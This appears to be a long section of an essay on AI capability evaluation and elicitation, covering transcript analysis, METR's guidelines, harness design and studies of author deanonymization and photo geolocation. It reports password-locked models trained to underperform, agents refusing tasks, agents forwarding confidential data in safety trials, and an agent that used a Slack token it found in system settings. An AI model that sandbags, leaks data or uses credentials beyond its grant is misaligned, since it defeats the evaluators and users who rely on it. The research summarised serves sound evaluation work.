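The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, lists Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as version 3.0, dated September 2025, in *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported practices with the Code's elicitation rules. These reported practices are more useful to look at than the wording of the developers' policies. For Anthropic's Claude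 Sonnet 4.5, for example, the institute notes flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in some tests on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

### Whether the strongest user makes every model look dangerous

A developer might object that every model will fail if testers always assume the strongest user. A state with expert hackers can break into a company's network with a poor model or none. If testers give the model that state's tools and staff, the test mostly measures the state's abilities. If every model then gets the same alarming result, the test can't help anyone decide which models to release.

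This is a good argument against applying one worst case to every danger. The Code avoids that by tying the misuse actors to a particular risk scenario. A state laboratory's abilities are irrelevant to the risk that a novice will copy a known weapon, and a test in a chat window won't help assess the risk that a state will steal the weights. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also depends on whether a team could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for this comparison. A state that already employs those specialists gains less from the model, so its success alone wouldn't show that the model is dangerous.

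The reply is weaker when the developer chooses the threat. Assuming a weak user makes a test cheaper and a reassuring result more likely, and a developer that wants to release its model has reason to prefer both. Openly released weights give the developer less choice, because a strong user can obtain them. In other cases, the best protection is to state the assumption precisely enough for others to dispute it. A developer might claim that, for the next six months, people without security training who use its chat product, with the current tools and up to 200 messages, will break into fewer than 5% of a set of test networks. A critic could then ask why the claim leaves out programming access, which the same people can buy, or what would happen if the product gained a new tool in the third month.

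## Finding out whether the interface is what fails

A model can have every tool its likely users would have and still score low on a test because of a fault in the interface. To look for such a fault, an evaluator can read the transcripts, separate the failures that a modest change would fix from those it wouldn't, change one channel at a time, and run control experiments. Reading comes first because it takes little effort and helps the evaluator choose which experiments to run.

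### Reading the transcripts

An evaluator can't tell from a pass rate why an agent failed, because all failures count the same. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents based on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. The harness told the agents to call a tool every turn, but two did so less than half the time. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages said something like "this can't be solved with the information provided", though some of those tasks may have been too hard for them.

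Some of the transcripts were as long as a novel, so evaluators have to choose what to read. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest including passes as well as failures, tasks with very different results on repeated attempts, runs that hit a limit, and cases where the model solved a hard task but failed an easier one. A text search finds standard errors such as "command not found". It works less well for refusals, which models phrase in many ways, so Dubois and colleagues had a language model classify whole transcripts. Such classifiers sometimes report things that never happened, so it helps to make them cite the relevant passage and to have people check a sample.

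Four signs in a transcript suggest a blocked channel:

- The agent stops after a few steps, often saying it has no access to something that the harness provides. It may not know what it can do.
- It repeatedly works out or looks up the same thing, such as a password it has already obtained. The harness may be dropping earlier results from the context.
- It makes malformed calls, with commands that don't exist or the wrong argument names. The instructions for the tool may be missing or wrong.
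- It makes steady progress and then suddenly loses it. A session may have expired, or the harness may have cut off part of the context.

A weak model can show all four signs with a perfectly good interface, so they only indicate what to test next.

The fault may also lie in the tasks. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the airline part of τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents. They looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy given to the agent. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors.

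Removing the flawed tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent could be expected to solve five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of only 1.6% on the flawed half. The original score had therefore made the agents look about half as reliable as they were on the sound tasks.

Reading transcripts can also expose scores that are too high. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one agent in the benchmark's official code had test questions among its worked examples.

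### METR's guidelines for sorting failures

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without evaluators having to do all that work. Evaluators tune the harness on development tasks, then use separate test tasks for the final score.

The evaluators begin with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model at least enough to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. The harness must at least let the model reason in writing, use a command line, and manage tasks too long for its context window. If there are several versions of the model or harness, they use whichever performs best.

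They then run the development tasks and sort the remaining failures into three types:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks. Examples include a harness that accidentally cuts off the instructions, an ethical refusal, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons incorrectly about a tricky technical concept.
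- A tradeoff has an easy fix for one kind of task that may cause problems in others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one told to check less may make more mistakes elsewhere.

METR counts a model's habit as spurious only if an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, and if its errors mostly go in the same direction. For example, always assuming that tasks should be easier than they are is a spurious failure, while estimating an approach's token use sometimes too high and sometimes too low is a real one.

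The evaluators fix every spurious failure on the development tasks and try to reduce the other two types. They stop when they have dealt with all the major causes, or with the top five if new ones keep appearing.

On the test tasks, evaluators count real failures as failures. When a failure is spurious, they can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. They can treat tradeoffs like spurious failures, or fix them during development and count any that remain as failures.

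Counting spurious failures as successes can give a much higher score than rerunning them. Suppose a model solves 10 of 50 test tasks, and 12 of its 40 failures are spurious. Counting those 12 as successes gives a score of 44%. If the evaluators rerun them instead and the model solves five, the score is 30%. The higher figure is a poor estimate of ability, because a run that crashed early doesn't show whether the model could have done the rest. It may still suit an evaluator who wants to rule out a danger and would rather overestimate the model's ability than underestimate it.

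The guidelines also include checks on the evaluators. Every failed run needs a written explanation, which a third party can compare with the transcript. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. If excluding or rerunning spurious failures lowers the total score, the evaluators may be gaming the test. METR suggests testing the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to act less capable unless given a password. A good procedure should uncover the model's full ability without the password.

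METR described all this as informed guesswork. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three types of failure behave as expected. It hoped a small, experienced team could do the work within a month. It also warned that misclassified failures could make the estimate too high or too low.

### Control experiments

A transcript can suggest a cause, but Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment. The evaluator should keep the model, tasks and budget the same, change one channel, and run enough trials to make luck an unlikely explanation.

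Changing channels one at a time can miss a fault when two are blocked. If the agent repairing the login system could neither see the test results nor make a second edit, fixing just one of those problems wouldn't help. When single changes don't help, the evaluator should try them together.

| Control | If the attempt succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Run a known solution through the harness | The tools and grader work, at least for that solution | Something is broken, and the model's score means little |
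| Restate a needed fact just before the model must use it | The harness had probably dropped or buried the fact | The model can't use the fact, or something else is wrong |
| Replace an image or other raw input with a perfect description of the scene | The model wasn't getting what it needed from the original input | The trouble probably lies in planning or acting |
| Accept the answer in another format | The model could solve the task but not in the required form | The model probably had no answer to give |
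| Have a skilled person use the same interface | The interface gives a person enough to work with | The interface probably leaves something out |

The first control should include a check that tools return complete results. A harness that shortens a long test log may remove the only line that shows the error.

Restating a fact also hints to the model that the fact matters. The evaluator can separate this hint from the effect on memory by restating the fact among several others the model has already seen. A scene description has the same weakness if its writer mentions only the relevant objects, so it should list everything visible. Even then, success with the description doesn't show whether the model sees poorly or the harness sent a blurred image. A sharper image would help settle that.

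Changing the answer format can change the task, as when a model writes a program for the Tower of Hanoi instead of listing the moves. A stricter control leaves the answer unchanged and relaxes only the grading. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case on CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark, where an overly strict grader underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

The person must see exactly what the model sees, including any shortened outputs. METR warns that people may have relied on information that the agent can't access, and that some websites block agents for behaving like bots. A person's success doesn't fully rule out the interface as the cause of the model's failure, since people can take notes and may learn an unfamiliar format faster than the model.

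### Missing instructions in ClawsBench

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, measured what happens when an agent has working tools but no instructions for them. They built simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive, and wrote 44 office tasks. Twenty were ordinary jobs, such as updating an on-call rota. The other 24 tested whether agents would do something harmful, such as forwarding confidential data. Agents worked through a command line, and software scored each run by comparing the services' databases before and after it. The study covered six models, four harnesses and 7,224 trials.

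Li and colleagues varied two kinds of instructions. "Skills" were files that an agent could load when it needed an explanation of a service's commands. A "meta prompt" gave ten general rules, five about safety and five about doing the work, such as processing every item instead of only the first few.

On OpenClaw, the only harness used with all six models, agents completed 39–63% of ordinary tasks with both kinds of instructions and 0–8% with neither. Across all the harnesses, 39–65% of runs without instructions ended within three steps and achieved nothing, compared with 0.5–7% of runs with both kinds. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, made one call that returned nothing, then responded that it had no access to the user's email, although the tools were there. Agents without the skill files also produced over a thousand errors by inventing commands.

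Li and colleagues call the low scores "an *information floor*, not a capability floor". The increase in scores after adding instructions supports this much more strongly than the early stops do, since the models' weights hadn't changed. The early stops alone wouldn't prove it, because an agent may also stop when a task is beyond its ability.

The agents may have lacked more than information. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, either the skills or the meta prompt alone raised success from near zero to about 55–60%, and adding the other did little. The meta prompt consisted of general rules, not a manual, so these models may mainly have needed encouragement to look for the tools. The harness also mattered. With neither the skills nor the meta prompt, GPT-5.4 completed 1% of ordinary tasks on OpenClaw and 30% on Codex, OpenAI's own harness. It searched its surroundings for tools in 4%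 of runs on OpenClaw and 80% on Codex.

One could argue that a capable agent should be able to work out an unfamiliar system for itself, and some agents did. In one run, GLM-5 found the address and access token for Slack among the system's settings and used them to post messages. A test of how an agent would cope alone in an unknown network should measure exploration too. But if the likely user can give the agent a manual, withholding one makes the model look weaker than it would be in use.

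The instructions also made agents more dangerous. On OpenClaw, the share of safety trials with a harmful action rose from 0–4% to 7–23%. Most agents without instructions had seemed safe because they couldn't find the tools.

The improvement may not be as large on other tasks, because Li and colleagues refined the instructions on the same tasks they used for scoring. Even with both kinds, the best model on OpenClaw failed more than a third of the ordinary tasks.

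### Mechanical failures in a small agent

Repairing the interface helped much less in McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues' *Three Roles, One Model* (2026). They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. A compressed version of the model failed 163 of them. GPT-4o classified 46 of these failures as mainly problems with logins and credentials, 43 as reasoning or planning errors, and 29 as calls with the wrong parameters.

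Many of these failures began when the agent called a function without reading its documentation. It got an error and guessed at the parameters until the failed attempts filled its context. By then it had lost the access tokens it had obtained earlier, so it began fetching them again and got stuck in a loop.

McClendon and colleagues responded by using the same model in three roles. One copy summarised the history and kept credentials word for word, a second chose the next action, and a third corrected the code. The third received the relevant documentation and the latest result but not the history, which kept it from repeating earlier mistakes.

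The success rate rose from 3.0% to 5.9% for the compressed model and from 5.4% to 8.9% for the full-precision model. Each setting had one attempt per task and the confidence intervals overlap, so the improvements may be partly due to chance. Nearly all the gains came on the easiest tasks.

In the compressed model, failures from wrong parameters fell from 29 to 15, while failures from reasoning or planning rose from 43 to 54. McClendon and colleagues suggest that the mechanical errors had been hiding weak planning. This is plausible, since an agent that gets past a malformed call can go on to fail at something harder, but the explanation relies on GPT-4o's labels for the failures. Credential failures fell only from 46 to 43, even though the summaries were designed to prevent them.

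On the hardest tasks, the copy that corrected the code sometimes invented access tokens because it couldn't see the real ones in the history. Fixing one channel can block another, so evaluators should read a few new transcripts after every change.

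## Widening what the model receives

When a control experiment suggests that the input channel is limiting a model's performance, an evaluator can either add something the model was missing or present the same content in another form. Changing only the form raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in one set of arithmetic tests.

### Letters and digits inside tokens

A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives the network a number for each one, so the network never receives the letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "raw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model must have learned how each token is spelled. GPT-4o often failed when tested on counting the r's in each of 7,790 words.

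A given token always has the same spelling, so the model's input already determines the letters, but in a form that is awkward for the model to use. If the model first writes the word out with spaces between the letters, each letter becomes a token that it can read at the next step. This only works if the model can spell the word, and *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) had to use models with about seven billion parameters because smaller ones spelled too poorly. A harness can avoid this problem by inserting the spaces itself.

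Digits cause similar trouble. Llama 3.1 8B groups them in threes from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), so it receives 1234 as "123" and "4" but 567 as a single token. To add these numbers, the model has to match the 5 in "567" with the 2 in "123", and the right match depends on how long each number is. Commas fix this by splitting 1,234 into "1" and "234", so that "234" lines up with "567".

*Tokenization counts* (2024) added commas in this way and raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% with eight worked examples in the prompt, and from 68.5% to 95.6% with one. Adding commas to the one-example prompt therefore raised accuracy by about 27 points, compared with about 7 points for adding seven more examples without commas.

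Tokenization doesn't explain every mistake of this kind. *CharBench* (2025) found that success at counting a letter depended much more on how often the letter occurred than on how the word was split. The split mattered more when the model had to locate a letter. An evaluator can check whether tokenization is causing a particular mistake by putting separators between the characters, as *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) did with strings that would otherwise have been merged into tokens of two to four letters. The same check would suit serial numbers or DNA sequences.

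### Enlarging part of an image

A harness can lose information when it shrinks an image. If it reduces a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, a street sign 40 pixels across becomes 10 pixels across. A crop-and-zoom tool lets the model specify a rectangle and see that part of the picture in more detail. OpenAI's o3 popularised this approach, according to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026).

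The measured gains vary a lot. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) compared a single view of the whole image with a system that could add a crop, and reported a 9.81-point improvement across six benchmarks for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model. The crop most closely related to the question wasn't always the one that improved the answer.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models that choose which parts of an image to zoom in on, using five benchmarks that require attention to fine detail. Zooming often improved performance only slightly over answering directly, and sometimes reduced it, while using many more tokens. The gains came mainly from a minority of attempts. In most of the others, the model's tool calls either had no bearing on its answer or came in an incoherent order.

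Even when a zoom helps, the extra detail may not be the reason. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) collects several competing explanations. In one experiment, crops from a 336-pixel version of the image gave most of the benefit of crops from the original, although they contained no new detail. In another, hiding the background raised accuracy, but enlarging the whole image did not. In a third, enlarging the whole image without adding detail changed many answers. The last two results are compatible because answers can change in both directions and leave average accuracy the same.

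An evaluator can tell these explanations apart by giving the model the same crop twice, once from the original file and once from the shrunken copy. If both crops help equally, the model already had the detail but couldn't use it.

Training complicates the comparison further. Developers often compare a model trained to use the zoom tool with the untrained version, so the weights and the harness both differ. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) addresses this by testing the model at several stages of training, with and without the tool. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) cites that analysis as evidence that part of the improvement comes from the model itself. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) trains models to gain the benefits of zooming without doing it at test time, but argues that image tools remain essential when they return information the model couldn't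 have predicted from the image it already has.

### A screenshot or a list of what is on the screen

A model that operates a computer can receive a screenshot or an accessibility tree, a structured description that operating systems and browsers produce for aids such as screen readers. In the trees that *Spider2-V* (2024) gives its agents, one line describes a push-button called "Chromium Web Browser" and gives its position and its size, 70 pixels wide and 64 high. An agent with only a screenshot has to estimate that position from the image. However, the tree gives little information about visual appearance, such as whether a chart looks right.

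*ScienceBoard* (2025) lets agents use either form or both. It also adds a fourth option, Set-of-Marks, in which the harness draws a numbered box around each element in the screenshot. The model can then refer to box 12 instead of working out coordinates.

*OSWorld-Human* (2025) compared these inputs by time and number of steps. The marked screenshots generally helped agents finish in fewer steps and added little delay. Adding the tree to a plain screenshot had mixed effects. The tree could add thousands of tokens to every step, and generating it took a long time in programs with many elements, such as the LibreOffice suite. Agents with the tree also took more steps in Chrome and Visual Studio Code.

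The tree can also be incomplete, out of date or misleading. *Tactile* (2026) notes that this is often the case in real applications, and recommends using the tree first and falling back on the image. Most current agents work mainly from screenshots. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark, uses screenshots for its main results and keeps the tree for alternative set-ups and debugging, so its main scores don't include whatever an agent might gain from the tree.

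### Inputs too long for the context window

Some inputs don't fit in the context window, and models often do worse on long inputs that do fit. The traditional remedy is retrieval. As *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes it, software cuts the documents into chunks, indexes them, and fetches the chunks that seem most relevant to the question. Newer systems let the model search repeatedly and change its plan as it reads. Both approaches work well when the answer lies in a few passages, but much less well when it depends on every line.

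*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposes keeping the input out of the model's context window. In a recursive language model (RLM), the harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model the input's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes code to examine parts of the input, and the harness returns a shortened version of what the code prints. The code can also send pieces of the input to a language model and save the replies as new variables. The process ends when the code stores a final answer.

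Suppose the input is a list of 5,000 questions, and the task is to count how many are about a person. A keyword search would miss many of them. Instead, the model can write a Python loop that sends the questions to a second model, 50 at a time, and adds up the results.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5, which has a context window of 272,000 tokens, on four tasks. The first is answering questions about codebases of up to 4.2 million tokens. The second is answering research questions about 1,000 documents, which total 6 to 11 million tokens. The third, OOLONG, has 131,000 tokens and requires labelling nearly every entry in a list and combining the labels. The fourth, OOLONG-Pairs, has only 32,000 tokens but requires comparing nearly every pair of entries. The table gives scores out of 100.

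| What GPT-5 was given | Code | Research | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole input in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| An agent with a retrieval tool | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Repeated summaries of the input | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in the prompt | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
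| RLM that cannot call a second model | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM that can | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The two OpenCode rows make the cleanest comparison because they differ mainly in where the input is placed. Moving it into a file raised the research score from 0 to 94. On the first two tasks, an ordinary coding agent with a file did slightly better than the RLM with a second model. The RLM has a clear advantage on OOLONG-Pairs, where the input would fill only about an eighth of GPT-5's context window, so lack of space can't explain the base model's score of 0.1.

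The comparison is somewhat uneven. To save money, the summarising method used GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, to write the summaries, so a better version might score higher. The last row reflects GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini together, since GPT-5-mini answered the calls. The RLM averaged $0.99 per research question, less than the estimated $1.50 to $2.75 it would have cost to have GPT-5-mini read all the documents.

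More elaborate versions sometimes did worse. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 66% on the code questions when it couldn't call a second model, 56% when it could, and 44% with three levels of calls. It made many syntax errors, which spread through the nested calls. On a benchmark of long reasoning problems, the RLM raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. Hints about how to divide the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0%.

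*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the study with two other open models, using 20 samples per condition and a single run. On a simple search for one phrase in a long text, both models scored 100% with the text in the prompt, but as RLMs, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 85% and Kimi K2 scored 90%. DeepSeek's average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 seconds. On OOLONG, running as an RLM lowered Kimi K2's score from 86.6% to 60.0% but raised DeepSeek's from 0% to 42.1%.

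Much of DeepSeek's large apparent gain in handling long inputs may have been a gain in formatting. Wang notes that in one baseline run, the model found the answers but scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format.

### Recognising authors and places

Some abilities are discovered only because someone happens to give a model the right input. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes pasting 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the most likely author. She got the same result through the API and on a friend's computer, so it's unlikely the model was reading her account details. It also recognised her as the author of a school progress report, a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier.

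Others soon tried it. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, reports that Opus 4.7 identified him although he is a very minor online writer. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) relays a test by the columnist Megan McArdle, in which Claude recognised her from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel. But Stevens found that the model could no longer name another blogger when he cut the extract much shorter. The model also failed to identify Piper's friends who publish little, although it sometimes named other people from the same social circle.

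These stories show that the ability exists but not how common it is, because a writer whom the model fails to recognise has little reason to publish an article about it. The model may also have identified some of the writers from their subject matter.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) systematically measured how well models can identify a text's author. The largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, but one member of the team had helped to run the conference and could check the answers. Each model received one review at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55.4% of the time, Gemini 4 Argon 37.7%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4%.

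The results depended heavily on who wrote the text. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of recent comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year, and 2% of comments by people who had not posted there at all. It named 76% of reviewers it had rated as very familiar and none it had rated as unknown. A longer or better-chosen extract can't help much if the model's weights contain no information about the writer.

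Desai and colleagues also varied how much of a text the model received. Opus 5.5 named an author for 12% of 34 recent papers when given five keywords about each, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the main text. The comparison is imperfect because the model was asked who wrote the paper only when it had the main text. With the shorter inputs, it was asked to name two researchers who work on the problem. Still, the rise from 53% to 76% suggests that knowing who works on a topic explains only part of the model's ability to identify authors.

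The harness strongly affected whether the model answered. Through Claude Code, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API. Claude Code could also reveal the answer. In an early run, it quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text the account holder had written. An evaluator who used only Claude Code could therefore have underestimated the model's ability in some cases and overestimated it in others.

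A model with web access can also identify people by collecting facts from their posts and searching for someone who matches. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues removed the direct identifiers from 338 Hacker News profiles that had linked to LinkedIn (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026). Their agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. They warn that people who had linked their accounts are probably easier to find than people trying to hide.

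Locating a photograph also depends on details that a person might overlook. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 outdoor photographs, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly revealed the location. They had models list the visual clues first, then narrow the location from a broad region to a point. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of the photographs within one kilometre of their true location and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, compared with 17.0% and 48.4% for GPT-5-mini. Neither was the strongest model available, so a stronger one might do better.

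General features such as climate and vegetation mostly helped the models find the right region, while small local details helped them find the street. When Shi and colleagues edited a few of those details to suggest a different place, Gemini's success rate within one kilometre fell to 3.8%. This shows that the details influenced the answer, but the edits added false clues as well as removing true ones, so it doesn't show how well the model would do without the details. The models may also have seen some of the photographs in training, since 479 came from existing collections.

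It is less clear how models compare with people at locating photographs. *GEO-Detective* (2025) cites tests in which models approached or surpassed human performance, but in *GeoExplain* (2025), which used street views, no model matched human accuracy.

### The case for open-ended observation

People can only write tests for abilities they have thought of, and a fixed task records only whether the model did one specified thing. A person who works with a model for an afternoon sees thousands of words of output in situations that no test designer chose, and may notice something nobody was looking for. Jane Goodall learned about chimpanzees similarly, by living near them for years and recording whatever they did.

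Chat training tends to make models cautious about bold guesses, so a model asked directly who wrote a text may refuse to answer even when it could name the author. Some early reports of author recognition came from people who were using GPT-4's base model, which has no chat training, to draft something else and hadn't asked it who they were.

Open-ended observation may also help evaluators anticipate what later models could do. Recognising an author is not very dangerous in itself, but a model that can connect a person with their pseudonymous account could write them a much more convincing fraudulent message. An evaluator who tests only how well a model writes such messages from a supplied profile would miss this risk.

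Piper's discovery supports this argument less than it first appears to, because it came from a fixed, though unusual, test rather than random exploration. She gives each new model her unpublished drafts and asks who wrote them. The successes also don't show that an hour of exploration finds more than an hour spent inventing unusual tests. Exploration produces false alarms too, because people remember striking guesses and forget dull ones.

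Exploration is a good way to find out what to measure. An evaluation team could set aside some time for unscripted work with long, varied and personal inputs, then write a controlled test for anything surprising. The informal reports of author recognition with Opus 4.7 date from April 2026, and Desai and colleagues published their measurements seven months later, in November. That delay matters if a developer has to decide about a release in the meantime.

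## Widening what the model can do

Even a model that has all the information it needs can act only through the requests its harness accepts. This action channel is expressive if one request can replace many small ones, the results come back in a form the model can use, and the harness reports errors. A debugger widens the channel for someone looking for software flaws, and a script does the same for someone filling in a spreadsheet.

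### Filling 500 cells

Suppose a spreadsheet lists 500 prices in pounds, and an agent must fill the next column with the same prices in dollars at a fixed exchange rate. If the agent uses a mouse and keyboard to click each cell and type its value, the task takes 1,000 actions. If it gets each action right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it fills the whole column correctly about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

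The agent may also run out of steps. The standard harness for OSWorld V2, a benchmark of 108 long tasks in desktop and web programs, allows 500 steps. At one action per step, it would get only halfway down the column.

With a code tool, the agent can write a script of about five lines that reads the prices, multiplies each by the exchange rate and saves the results. It can run the script in one action. If the agent writes a correct script 95% of the time, it completes the task 95% of the time, whether there are 500 cells or 50,000. The script can also print the number of cells it filled and a few sample values, whereas an agent with screenshots has to scroll through the column to check it. If a cell contains "n/a" instead of a price, the script will probably stop with an error message that points to the problem.

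This comparison somewhat understates how efficient a mouse and keyboard can be, since a practised user would type one formula and copy it down the column in a few actions. But copying down is itself a command that replaces 500 small ones, and it wouldn't help if each value had to come from a different document. Scripts can also do more damage, since a wrong exchange rate in a script spoils all 500 cells, while a mistake in typing a single value spoils only one. Some programs can't be scripted at all. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes mouse-and-keyboard control as slow and brittle but notes that it works with any graphical program.

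### SWE-agent and its successors

In 2024, most coding agents used tools made for people, such as the Linux command line. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, argued that language models are a new kind of user and need an interface of their own. They watched GPT-4 Turbo struggle with an ordinary shell, where it had no simple way to change a few lines of a file and got no warning when an edit broke the code. They then built a small set of commands to replace the ones that caused trouble:

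- Search commands list where a word or file name occurs. If there are more than 50 matches, the harness withholds the list and asks for a narrower search.
- A file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below.
- An edit command replaces a range of lines and immediately shows the result. If the edit introduces a syntax error, the harness discards it, explains the error and asks the model to try again.

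With these commands, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real faults from Python projects. The previous best system, which retrieved relevant files and had the model write a fix in one go, solved 3.8%.

Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the interface at a time on a subset of 300 tasks.

| Interface given to GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
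| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Viewer that shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Ordinary shell, with a worked example | 11.0% |
| Ordinary shell, without one | 7.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points comes from comparing SWE-agent with a worked example in its prompt to the shell without one. The gain is 7 points when both prompts include an example and 9 when neither does (SWE-agent scored 16.3% without its example). The gain is still large, but some of the smaller differences in the table amount to fewer than a dozen tasks and may be partly due to chance.

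The syntax check helped because errors compounded. An attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%.

Newer models need much less of this help. The same research group later wrote mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines whose only tool, according to SWE-agent's project page, is the command line. It has scored over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people checked for fairness. Both the models and the tasks differ from those of 2024, so these figures don't show what the purpose-built commands would add today. SWE-bench now has a separate ranking in which every model uses mini-SWE-agent, so that differences between harnesses don't affect the comparison.

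*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested more directly whether specialised tools still matter. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 on 100 software-repair tasks and 93 computing tasks, three times each. Each agent worked with its usual tools, with a command line but no special editing tools, or with a single tool that ran code. Restricting an agent to the code tool changed its success rate by less than three percentage points in every comparison.

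The tools had more effect on cost. The code tool alone was 24.6% cheaper than the next cheapest option for Claude on the computing tasks, and 19.9% cheaper for Codex on the repairs. For Claude on the repairs, it was 14.4% more expensive, though that difference could be due to chance. With Codex, the researchers could enforce some of the restrictions only by instructing the agent to follow them, but judging by the logs, it rarely broke them.

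All three sets of tools let the agent run code, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could do without running code. GPT-4 Turbo also had a shell, and it still benefited greatly from ready-made commands. The difference is probably that newer models are better at combining basic commands themselves. An evaluator testing a small or older model may therefore still need to build an interface that a frontier model no longer requires.

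### Code or fixed-format calls

Most harnesses have the model request a tool in a fixed format called JSON, giving the name of one function and a value for each argument. A harness can instead let the model write a short program that calls the functions. The program can pass one result to the next call, repeat a call for every item in a list, or run different steps depending on what a call returns.

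CodeAct (2024), an early comparison of code and JSON for calling tools, reported up to 20% higher success with code on tasks with several tools, in 30% fewer turns. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 14 models on 309 questions from a standard test of function calling. Eleven models did at least as well with code as with JSON. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra gained the most from code, at 10.6 points each.

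The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, did 20 to 27 points worse with code. They kept writing a backslash and the letter n where the program needed a real line break, so any script longer than one line failed. Their results lowered code's average across all 14 models to 77.0%, slightly below JSON's 78.6%. Patel and colleagues call this a capability gap, because the instructions had told the models to use real line breaks. An evaluator following METR's guidelines would more likely call it a spurious failure, since a harness could probably detect and repair the mistake.

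The format mattered more when a task needed many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 could make up to 70 separate JSON calls in one reply without leaving any out. With 72 calls its success rate fell to 75%, and with 100 it fell to zero. When it wrote code instead, it succeeded every time with both 72 and 100 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol had no such limit with JSON, at least up to 100 calls.

These tests measured only whether the model wrote the right calls. The functions were dummies that returned their own arguments, so when one call needed the real result of another, the model had to work out that result itself. Real tools return results the model can't predict, and code may help either more or less with those than it did in these tests.

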